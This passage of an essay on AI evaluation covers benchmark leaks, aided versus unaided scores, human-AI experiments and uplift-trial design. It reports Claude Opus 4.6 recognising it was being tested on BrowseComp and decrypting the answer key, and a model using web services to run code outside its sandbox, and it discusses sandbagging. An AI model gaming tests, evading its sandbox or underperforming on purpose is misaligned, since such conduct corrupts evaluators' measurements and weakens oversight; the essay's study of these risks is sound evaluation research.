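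An agent's memory can also spoil a test of its search skills. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents really search or only verify what they already know. An agent that remembers an answer and looks up one page to confirm it will seem excellent at research.

### The model that found the answer key

BrowseComp tests how well models find hard-to-find information on the web. Its 1,266 answers are encrypted in the published files, so an ordinary search shouldn't reveal them. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic found two runs in which the model obtained the answers anyway, and it published an account by Russell Coleman, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*.

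The model began with ordinary searches. When they failed, it identified the question's structure as unusual, inferred that the question might be a test, and worked out which benchmark it came from. According to The Decoder, the model then found the encryption method and password in public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (ypyl, 2026) reports that one such run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median.

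This is very good web research, and we may even learn more about the model's abilities from it than from the intended answer. But BrowseComp scores are meant to predict how the model would do on other hard searches, most of which have no answer key.

Anthropic found 11 problems in all where the answer came from benchmark materials, and most involved ordinary leaks. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's list of the usual sources: academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (public discussions of software problems). Even if the model would have failed all 11 without the leaks, its score would fall by only 0.87 percentage points. That is too little to matter for most comparisons, although it covers only the leaks Anthropic detected.

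All 11 cases came from a set-up in which several agents worked together. The rate was 0.87 per cent in that set-up and 0.24 per cent with a single agent, which ypyl presents as a 3.7-fold difference. But if the single agent attempted all 1,266 problems, 0.24 per cent is only three cases. If the two set-ups were equally prone to leaks, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about one time in 17. A real difference is plausible because more agents do more searching, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

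The web also changes as agents search it. Anthropic's account, as quoted in a discussion on Tildes, describes shopping sites that automatically create a lasting page for whatever a visitor searches for, even if they don't sell it. One agent's query about an obscure blog post can therefore become a page that a later agent finds. Leaks through search can accumulate for as long as people keep using the benchmark, whereas leaks in a model's training data are fixed once training ends.

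### When the help comes from another model

A tool can also be another model. Anthropic sells an arrangement in which a cheap model handles most of a task and consults an expensive one when it gets stuck. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, its small model Haiku scored 19.7 per cent on BrowseComp when working alone and 41.2 per cent with the larger Opus as its advisor. The gain was smaller for Sonnet, a mid-sized model, which improved by only 2.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual with the same kind of help.

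The 41.2 per cent is an aided score, and it raises the same question as Ben's did. It measures what a customer would get from the pair, but it doesn't show that Haiku has become a better searcher, because Haiku would fall back to 19.7 per cent if Opus were unavailable. To find out what Haiku contributes, testers also need the score Opus gets alone under the same conditions. Anthropic's product documentation, *Advisor tool*, tells customers to expect quality close to what the advisor would achieve alone, at a lower price, in which case Haiku's main contribution would be to save money.

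A test can involve delegation that nobody planned. Fable's safeguards block certain requests, and a weaker Claude model can answer those instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, found that the model ranked at or near the top when testers let the weaker model fill in. It ranked significantly lower when they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. In one independent test on HLE, Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the questions and scored 53 per cent. Anthropic reported 59.0 per cent without tools, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. The refusals may explain part of the difference, but the two tests may also have differed in other ways.

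The combined score is useful to a customer who will use Fable with the substitute switched on, but not to a researcher tracking the progress of a single model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* handles this well by labelling the Intelligence Index score of 65 "Max, Default Fallback", which shows both the effort setting and the arrangement for refusals.

Several copies of one model can also work as a team. Anthropic compared a single Fable 5.1 agent with two kinds of team on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Five agents working as equals reached a score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent took. A lead agent that could create any number of helpers achieved the highest final score. Opus 5 again acted as a substitute, completing at least one turn after a refusal in 72 per cent of the runs, although this affected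 fewer than 1 per cent of turns overall. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare set-ups, not as absolute measures.

These results matter for judging risk because developers usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and testing it alone may miss what it can do with other models. Testing it alone would be enough if a group of models could never do more than its strongest member, and if that member's safeguards also stopped it from contributing harmless-looking parts of a harmful task. The ProgramBench result is evidence against the first condition. The second is hard to guarantee because one small request may contain no information about the rest of the task.

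A developer can't recall a weak model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it up. In two years, people may be using it with models that didn't exist when the developer tested it. No pre-release test can cover every future combination, but a tester can at least pair a new model with the strongest one already available and report the new model's score alone and the pair's score.

### Why a failed test can't rule a danger out

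The effort testers put into elicitation affects the results of any benchmark. Poor elicitation makes a model look worse than its rivals on an ordinary benchmark, but it can make a dangerous model look safe on a test for dangerous capabilities.

A score without tools is best read as a minimum. A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or not have been given the right tools, instructions or time. Suppose a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model able to read 80 per cent of specialist charts. Fable 5.1 would have scored 42.6 per cent on the version without tools, so the regulator would not have required the safeguards. Anyone who then gave the model a cropping tool and a place to run code would have raised its score to 86.2 per cent.

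People can also improve a model's performance after its release without retraining it. A different harness raised the score on GDP.pdf from 29.8 to 72.7 per cent. If a developer finds a model safe in March, it has tested the model only with the harnesses available then, and users will have newer ones by September.

Repeated attempts matter too. As with the AI floor, 29 failures in 29 runs show only that the chance of success is below 0.10. If the chance were just under 0.10, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is a concern for software, because an attacker can often tell immediately whether a program works. It matters less where checking each attempt is slow or expensive, as it often is in a laboratory.

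An average success rate can hide how much repeated attempts would help. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 10 per cent chance on every task, 20 attempts at each would solve about 88 of them. If it always solves ten and never solves the other ninety, 20 attempts would still solve only ten. Results on real benchmarks can be closer to the second case. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, a given model's success rate was either at least 80 per cent or at most 20 per cent on two-thirds of the tasks. Testers should therefore report results for each task. A success rate of at most 20 per cent can still mean either that the model can't do the task or that it would solve it within a few dozen attempts.

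Fable 5.2 got its best score on FrontierCode at the second-highest setting, so testers can't assume that the maximum setting will give the best result. They have to try several settings and take the best score, which multiplies the cost of testing.

Safeguards are another obstacle, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could have done. Anthropic therefore runs some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, this version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated, which left it unclear whether the test measured the ability to influence real people.

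Finally, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of it in Mythos 5.1. It is still worth checking for, because a model has to suspect it is being tested before it can sandbag, and Opus 4.6 identified during BrowseComp both that it was being tested and which test it was taking.

### What the remedies cost

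The most direct way to protect benchmark questions from leaking is to keep them private. OpenAI is building its own private tests, according to The Decoder. But outsiders can't check private questions, and benchmark questions are wrong surprisingly often. Experts who reviewed the 71 physics problems in CritPt for Anthropic corrected the wording of 31 because it was ambiguous, incomplete or contained typing errors. The auditors of SWE-bench Verified could find its faulty tests because they could read them. With a private benchmark, everyone else has to trust that its owner checked it as carefully, which is harder when the owner also sells one of the models being tested.

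Another option is to use questions more recent than the model's training data. ArXivMath takes new problems each month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. The June 2026 edition has only 49 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points, and a change in scores between months may come from the problems instead of the models. The training data can also overlap with the test, since Mythos 5.1's runs to June 2026 and Anthropic says it hasn't checked whether the June abstracts were included. New questions only stop a model from answering from memory. An agent with a search engine can still look up an answer that comes from a published abstract, even on the day the test is released.

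Testers can limit leaked answers from search by blocking sources. For HLE, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the benchmark, both in search results and when the model tries to open a page. Such a list is never complete. Opus 4.6, for example, found a second copy of BrowseComp's answers. Anthropic also found that a model allowed to open any address could use public web services to run its own code outside the area where it was supposed to stay. It now lets the model open only addresses that have already appeared in its search results or on pages it has read. This restriction is sensible, but the score is then for a system with less freedom than some users will give it. Blocking can also remove useful science that appears on the same page as a leaked answer.

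Reading the transcripts afterwards catches some of what the blocks miss. Anthropic has Claude Opus 5 read every HLE transcript and flag any in which the model seems to have taken an answer from a source about the benchmark. It marks confirmed cases as wrong. At up to 1 million tokens for each of the 2,500 questions, the reviewer could have to read 2.5 billion tokens. The penalty may also be slightly unfair, since the model might have solved some of the questions without the leak. Reviewing transcripts also can't catch answers that the model remembered.

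Matching budgets makes comparisons fairer. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting in the launch comparison on FrontierCode, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium. Fable scored 49.1 per cent and Gemini 41.1, but those scores don't show how much of Fable's lead came from the extra effort.

Testers who want to give models equal resources first have to decide which resource to equalize. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, yet it scored almost the same on FrontierCode for $6.72 a task, compared with $12.82 for Opus. Equal token budgets would therefore compare the two models differently from equal dollar budgets. The Center for AI Safety goes further and tests all models with the same set-up, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Differences in set-up then can't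 explain differences in scores, but the shared set-up may handicap a model that works better in another one. That can be reasonable for a leaderboard, but it is a mistake in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a malicious user would choose whatever set-up worked best.

Reporting results both with and without tools takes up to twice as many runs, and Artificial Analysis puts the cost of testing Fable 5.2 at $26.54 a task. Reporting both shows how much of a score depends on the tools, though it doesn't stop any leak. A sudden rise in that share on a closed-book test is a good reason to read the transcripts. A tester who can afford only one condition can leave the tools out to study what a model has learned, but needs to include them to check whether it is dangerous.

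## Experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and both together

Most benchmarks score AI alone, and most examinations score people without AI. An employer whose staff work with an assistant wants the aided score, the score of people and AI together, which is the most expensive to measure because it requires both people and a model. Researchers have now measured two or all three scores on the same tasks in a number of studies, and so far neither of the cheaper scores has predicted the aided score well.

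### From the AI's score to the aided score

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and turned them into conversations between people and chatbots. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned $5 plus 10 cents for every correct answer, and could use the chatbot however they liked as long as they sent it at least one message. About half had to commit to their own answer before opening the chat, and the rest could go straight to the chatbot. The researchers also ran each model alone 50 times on every question.

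The AI-alone score depended heavily on the answer format. Many leaderboards require the model to reply with a single letter, which prevents it from working through the question first. Scores obtained this way differed from the scores of people working with the AI by 21 percentage points on average. When the model could answer in its own words, the average difference fell to 10 points.

Even the better method did poorly on individual questions. Across questions, the correlation between AI-alone and aided accuracy was about 0.45. If aided people had simply matched the AI's accuracy on each question, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, and below 1 only by chance, because a limited number of people answered each question. Combining the AI-alone score with the unaided score helped somewhat. For people who went straight to the AI, the combined score had a correlation of 0.63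 with aided accuracy, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between questions.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models, from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people went straight to the AI and 5 when people answered on their own first.

The transcripts show how the AI's advantage was lost. In a benchmark, the AI gets the question more or less word for word and its answer counts. Only 34 per cent of the conversations went like that. On some questions GPT-4o was right in all 50 of its solo runs, yet more than 300 conversations about those questions ended in a wrong answer. The people in them would have done better to copy and paste, as Ben did. In 36 per cent of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person didn't use it. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly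 different question or left out something essential.

People working with the AI also sometimes correctly answered questions that the model almost never solved alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer at some point. In the rest, the person chose correctly even though the model never gave the right answer, but with four options, some of those choices must have been lucky guesses.

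The losses were larger in a trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each read a scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and had to name conditions that might explain it and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

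Given the whole scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent and less than 44.2 per cent of cases. The control group did about as well on the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. The control group could search the web, so its results aren't unaided scores, but they show that the chatbots added nothing to what people would have done anyway.

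The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with about 95 per cent when given the full scenario, partly because people left out details. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

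More information was lost between the chatbots' replies and people's final answers. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations but reached the person's final answer in about a third of cases. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct, while 38.7 per cent of the conditions in people's final answers were correct. So people had little success telling good suggestions from bad ones, and their answers were only slightly more accurate than the unfiltered list.

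Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants. The first was questions from medical licensing exams, matched to the scenarios by topic. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on these questions when the people using them scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenarios. The second was simulated patients, played by another language model. They named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but did well on different scenarios from real people. Chang and colleagues had more success with a simulated user trained on the real conversations from their study. On new questions, its accuracy correlated with real people's at about 0.64, up from about 0.4 before the training. This could make later tests cheaper, although researchers must first run the experiment with people to collect the training conversations.

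The participants in the medical experiment were also paid £2.25 each to pretend to be ill. Someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

### From the unaided score to the aided score

An employer who can test applicants only without AI needs to know whether the best people alone are also the best with an assistant. Riedl and Weidmann examined this using the ChatBench data, with 667 people and an extended version of the item response model described earlier. They give each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with the AI. Each question has a difficulty β when someone works alone, and the AI changes it by an amount γ. The chances of a correct answer are then

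alone: 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

with AI: 1 / (1 + e^(−(κ − β − γ)))

The model can separate the two abilities because the experiment assigned questions at random, so some people answered a given question alone and others with the AI. If the AI makes a question easier for everybody, γ accounts for the change. If Asha does better with the AI than the difficulty of her questions would predict, the model's estimate of her κ rises. The model also estimates the correlation between θ and κ across the whole sample. If κ were just θ plus a fixed bonus, a model with one ability per person would predict people's answers equally well. Riedl and Weidmann tested both models on held-out answers, and the two-ability model predicted them better by about five standard errors.

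The correlation between θ and κ was 0.34 among all participants (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.54) and 0.64 among those who had answered six questions alone instead of three (0.48 to 0.79). The second estimate is probably more reliable, because three answers provide very little information about a person.

Suppose that people's ability alone and their ability with the AI both follow a bell curve. If two people are picked at random, the chance that the one who is better alone is also better with the AI is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the two abilities. This is 61 per cent for a correlation of 0.34 and 72 per cent for 0.64, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. An employer who used unaided ability to choose between two applicants for AI-assisted work would therefore pick the weaker one between 28 and 39 per cent of the time. An employer using a real test would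 make this mistake more often, because tests measure unaided ability with some error.

These mistakes would usually matter less than they used to, because people's abilities are closer together when they work with AI. The variance in ability fell from 1.39 alone to 0.58 with the AI. In a further analysis, Riedl and Weidmann found that working with AI roughly halved the effect of unaided ability on performance. One extra unit of unaided ability would raise someone's chance of answering a question correctly from 50 to 73 per cent when working alone, but only from 50 to 61 per cent with the AI. Part of this narrowing comes from the test itself, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

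It's less clear what the second ability consists of. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but showed no clear sign of doing better alone. But the ratings were based on the messages, and a well-specified message may get a good reply whatever its writer was thinking, as Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge.

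### Better than people, worse than the better partner

In the best-known summary of this research, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and both together. They measured each difference in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but scored 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The summary predates most experiments with chatbots, and most of the systems it covers were older ones that classified or predicted things and could not hold a conversation.

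The same researchers have since built an automated version that updates itself and covers only generative AI. The October 2026 edition, described in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The gain over people alone was 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average aided person at about the 70th percentile of unaided people, and the shortfall was 0.35 standard deviations.

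Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include an AI-alone score. The 2024 analysis included only studies that reported one, and the new analysis dropped that requirement. So in more than 90 per cent of the recent comparisons, readers can see that people did better with AI but can't tell whether the people contributed anything. The 171 may also be unusual, and results varied so much between studies that the average poorly predicts the result for any particular job. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because the pair is measured against the better of the human-alone and AI-alone averages, and the higher of two measured averages is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

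How the AI is scored when it works alone can reverse the conclusion, even within one experiment. Riedl and Weidmann report that people working with GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone, which got 71 per cent. Chang and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, found that when they let GPT-4o answer in its own words, people working with it did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57 per cent of the questions and better on only 15 per cent. The two papers probably scored the models differently, since they also report different gaps between GPT-4o and Llama working alone (32 points against 25). A tester who handicaps the AI when it works alone will credit the person with gains that better prompting would have produced.

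### After the assistant is switched off

A few experiments have retested people after taking the assistant away, to measure how using the AI changed their own ability rather than how well they perform with it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot called GPT Base, and others with GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards to protect learning. After the researchers withdrew access, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. The researchers think students had used GPT Base as a crutch. If so, their practice work would have led teachers to overestimate what they knew.

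*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among working programmers. In this Anthropic experiment, 52 people who used Python at least weekly had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without using AI.

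All 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, though other trials with programmers have measured speed on more realistic work. They did clearly worse on the quiz, averaging 50 per cent against 67 per cent for those without AI, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

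Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who only asked for code and pasted it in averaged 39 per cent. Two others who also had the assistant write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the code, averaged 86 per cent. A manager who saw only the finished code would have had trouble telling the two groups apart. However, the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been better learners.

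The experiment nearly failed because people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of them did so, and in the second, about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure that the control group worked unaided.

Both experiments involved people learning something new. The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived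 with 648 AI-free examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

The study was observational and didn't randomise doctors to use AI or go without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that general trends, seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

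A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rougher measure than adenoma detection. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment, the rate following removal was no different from the rate before the AI was introduced. Experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent throughout.

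Timing is one possible explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the decline may be temporary. But the inexperienced Norwegians were also gaining practice over many months, which could have hidden a loss, and the experienced ones got no benefit from the AI and may never have relied on it. It is still unclear whether AI erodes an established skill, so employers have a reason to repeat unaided tests instead of relying on results from before the AI was introduced.

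### What an unaided score is still good for

An unaided test would have been a poor way to find the people who did best with ChatBench's assistants, but it measures other things that employers and teachers care about. In the coding experiment, everyone with AI finished the work, and only the quiz showed that many of them hadn't learned the library. The quiz was also the better sign of who could check an assistant's code, since the largest gap was in finding errors. In the medical trial, people often had the right condition in front of them and didn't recognise it, which suggests what happens when people lack such knowledge. An unaided score is also the natural guide to how someone will cope when the tool is off, as it was for the Polish doctors on some days.

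Scores with and without AI overlap in that both partly reflect how well a person can check answers. In ChatBench, a person's own knowledge still mattered when they used an AI assistant, but about half as much as usual. An employer who needs people to check an AI's work could therefore give some weight to an unaided test, but would also have to observe them doing the checking.

### Whether better models leave the person anything to do

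Differences in people's aided scores may be temporary, since everyone could get the same score if AI alone answered every question correctly. Some evidence points in this direction. GPT-4o already did better on ChatBench's mathematics questions alone than with a person. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Some novices in biology trials have also scored below the models they were using. People and AI working together fell further short of the better partner alone in the 2026 meta-analysis than in the 2024 one, although the studies differ too much to establish a trend.

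A better model doesn't help someone who fails to give it the problem or doesn't believe its answer. Most of GPT-4o's lead over Llama disappeared when people worked with the models. Riedl and Weidmann also looked at cases where someone was right alone and wrong with the AI. These were less common with GPT-4o than with Llama, but in most of the GPT-4o cases, its advice had been correct.

They also found that skill at working with AI helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. We would expect the opposite if the skill mostly consisted of correcting the AI's mistakes. For a strong collaborator using GPT-4o, the extra benefit was about 0.5 in log-odds when a question was one standard deviation easier for the AI. Near the top of the range, that would raise a score only from 95 to 97 per cent. Skill can therefore keep the same benefit in log-odds while making less and less difference to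 marks as scores approach the maximum.

All of these conversations involved models from 2024, and today's are far stronger. Bean and colleagues think newer models will do better on medical benchmarks, but they say it's unclear whether patients will benefit or the gap between the two scores will just widen. An assistant that can read the patient's records or the exam paper directly doesn't need the person to describe the problem, which would remove one of the two places where information was lost. The person would still have to decide whether to accept the answer, and in the medical trial more correct answers were lost at that step than at the first.

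## How an uplift trial is designed, and what weakens it

The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues had the basic form of an uplift trial, including random assignment to the groups. Without random assignment, researchers could confuse the effect of the AI with other differences between users and non-users, because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or motivated. Developers and governments now use uplift trials to judge whether a new model would make it much easier to do something dangerous.

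### Two ways to state the gain

An uplift trial estimates average performance with AI access minus average performance without it. If 40 per cent of people with access complete a task and 20 per cent of the control group do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Some researchers divide instead of subtracting, and would report that AI doubled the success rate.

When success is rare, the ratio of the two success rates and the difference between them can leave very different impressions. If 1 per cent of people succeed without AI and 3 per cent with it, AI triples the success rate, which sounds alarming, but adds two percentage points, which doesn't. That is 20 extra successes in 1,000 attempts, whereas going from 20 to 40 per cent would only double the rate but produce 200 extra. An employer would care about the number of extra successes. If each success were a catastrophe, the tripling would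 matter too, because the same number of attempts would lead to three times as many expected catastrophes. Readers can work out either figure if the report gives both success rates.

Ratios are also unstable in small trials. With 100 people in each group, success rates of 1 and 3 per cent mean one success against three. If AI made no difference, four successes would still split at least that unevenly about six times in ten. If the control group had no successes, the ratio would be undefined.

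*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies improvement, although access to AI can also make people perform worse, and that organisations define it differently. OpenAI, for instance, has used it for changes between versions of a model. Here, "uplift" covers both gains and losses.

### Threat model, participants and tasks

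Much of what researchers know about running these trials is unpublished, because the work is commercially or militarily sensitive. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them on biology, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence of how developers test their own models.

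The design starts from a threat model, a description of who might do what harm, by what route and with what resources. Any real goal has many routes, but a trial can usually study only one or two. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. The interviewees suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers, before the trial begins, how well the chosen task represents the real one and what each possible result would imply. That makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards.

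Researchers can't recruit terrorists as participants, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Another suggested using the phased release of new products, in which some customers get access before others for reasons unrelated to their skill. This can give researchers real lawyers or programmers to study, but not malicious users.

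*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 2026) defines the target population by a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants in the biology trial had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a relevant degree. The researchers reason that people below the minimum couldn't act on a model's advice and people above the maximum wouldn't need it. The second claim is debatable, because experts might also work faster or attempt something harder with AI, and a trial that excludes them can't detect that.

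The task then has to be safe, affordable and realistic, and these aims conflict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that participants may have to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous agent, and that the substitute may be easier or harder to make than the agent itself. McCaslin and colleagues also interviewed people with experience of uplift trials, many of whom were highly doubtful about tasks done entirely on paper. Laboratory work is more convincing, but it takes longer and limits participants to the equipment in the room.

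Long tasks also make success rare. Suppose a task has five steps, and unaided people have a 50 per cent chance of passing each. Only about 3 per cent will pass all five. If AI raises the chance to 65 per cent per step, about 12 per cent will. With 50 people in each group, that is roughly two complete successes against six, a gap that chance could easily produce. But if everyone attempts every step, the average number passed rises from 2.5 to 3.25, a gap more than three times its standard error. Several practitioners therefore favoured measuring each step separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, also recommends this and adds that researchers should watch how people use the AI. In the pilot, the AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment and confused the volunteers, which a pass-or-fail result would have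 hidden.

Scoring steps separately can also mislead. If AI helps with four steps and nobody can do the fifth, the average score will rise while the threat stays the same. A report needs both the step scores and the number of people who finished every step.

### What the control group may use

Uplift is always relative to what the control group has. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers already had software that completed their lines of code before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, existed. A trial comparing Copilot with a plain text editor would measure something different from a trial comparing it with that earlier software, and both could be correct.

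In trials of planning for biological weapons, Anthropic gave the control group basic internet resources and the other group Claude as well, because it considered the internet the most easily accessible alternative to AI. An internet-only group was once clearly a group without AI, but search engines now place AI-written answers above their results, and AI has written some of the pages underneath. Participants in the control group can therefore get an AI's advice through an ordinary search without breaking any rules. McCaslin and colleagues mention one attempt to avoid this by limiting the control group to "2023 level online resources", but observe that parts of the internet no longer look as they did in 2023. They suggest blocking certain search engines and websites.

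Researchers have to remove AI from search to learn what AI contributes in total, but they should leave it in to learn what a new model adds to the tools people already have, since a real user would have it too. The interviewees mainly recommended stating what technology the AI is displacing and matching the control group to the decision the trial is meant to inform.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

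Contamination occurs when people assigned to work without AI use it anyway, which dilutes the estimated effect by making the two groups more alike. A trial that runs for several days gives them many chances to do so, such as at home in the evening. One practitioner expected more cheating in these trials than in drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't obtain the drug. But *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* describes contamination in medical trials as not uncommon, because patients hear that a treatment is promising and look for it elsewhere.

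The size of the dilution is easy to work out. Suppose the success rate is 20 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as anyone else. The control group's success rate will be

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 per cent

The measured gain is then 15 points instead of 20, and the ratio is 1.6 instead of 2. In a trial of a dangerous capability, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

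Excluding the people who cheated, as some of the interviewees recommended, can make the estimate worse, because cheats aren't a random quarter of the group. Suppose they would all have failed on their own. The other three-quarters must then have a success rate of 26.7 per cent to give an overall unaided rate of 20. If the researchers drop the cheats, they will compare the AI group's 40 per cent with 26.7 and report a gain of 13.3 points, which is further from the truth than if they had done nothing. The estimate is too low because dropping the cheats removes weak members from the control group but not from the AI group.

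*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead makes the primary analysis intention-to-treat, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did. This gives the diluted 15 points but preserves the random assignment. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect on people whose use of AI depended on their assignment by dividing the measured gain by the difference between the groups in the share who used AI. Here everyone in the AI group and a quarter of the control group used it, so the estimate is 15/0.75, or 20 points. If a tenth of the AI group had never opened the assistant, that group's success rate would be 38 per cent, the measured gain would be 13 points, and dividing by 0.90 − 0.25 would again give 20.

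This is an instrumental-variable estimate, a method that *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* explains for medical trials with the same problem. It assumes that group assignment affects success only through the use of AI. It also requires knowing the true rate of cheating. If the researchers detect only 10 of every 25 secret users, they will divide 15 by 0.90 and get 16.7 points. The method also can't remove the effect of AI answers in search, because everyone in the control group is exposed to them.

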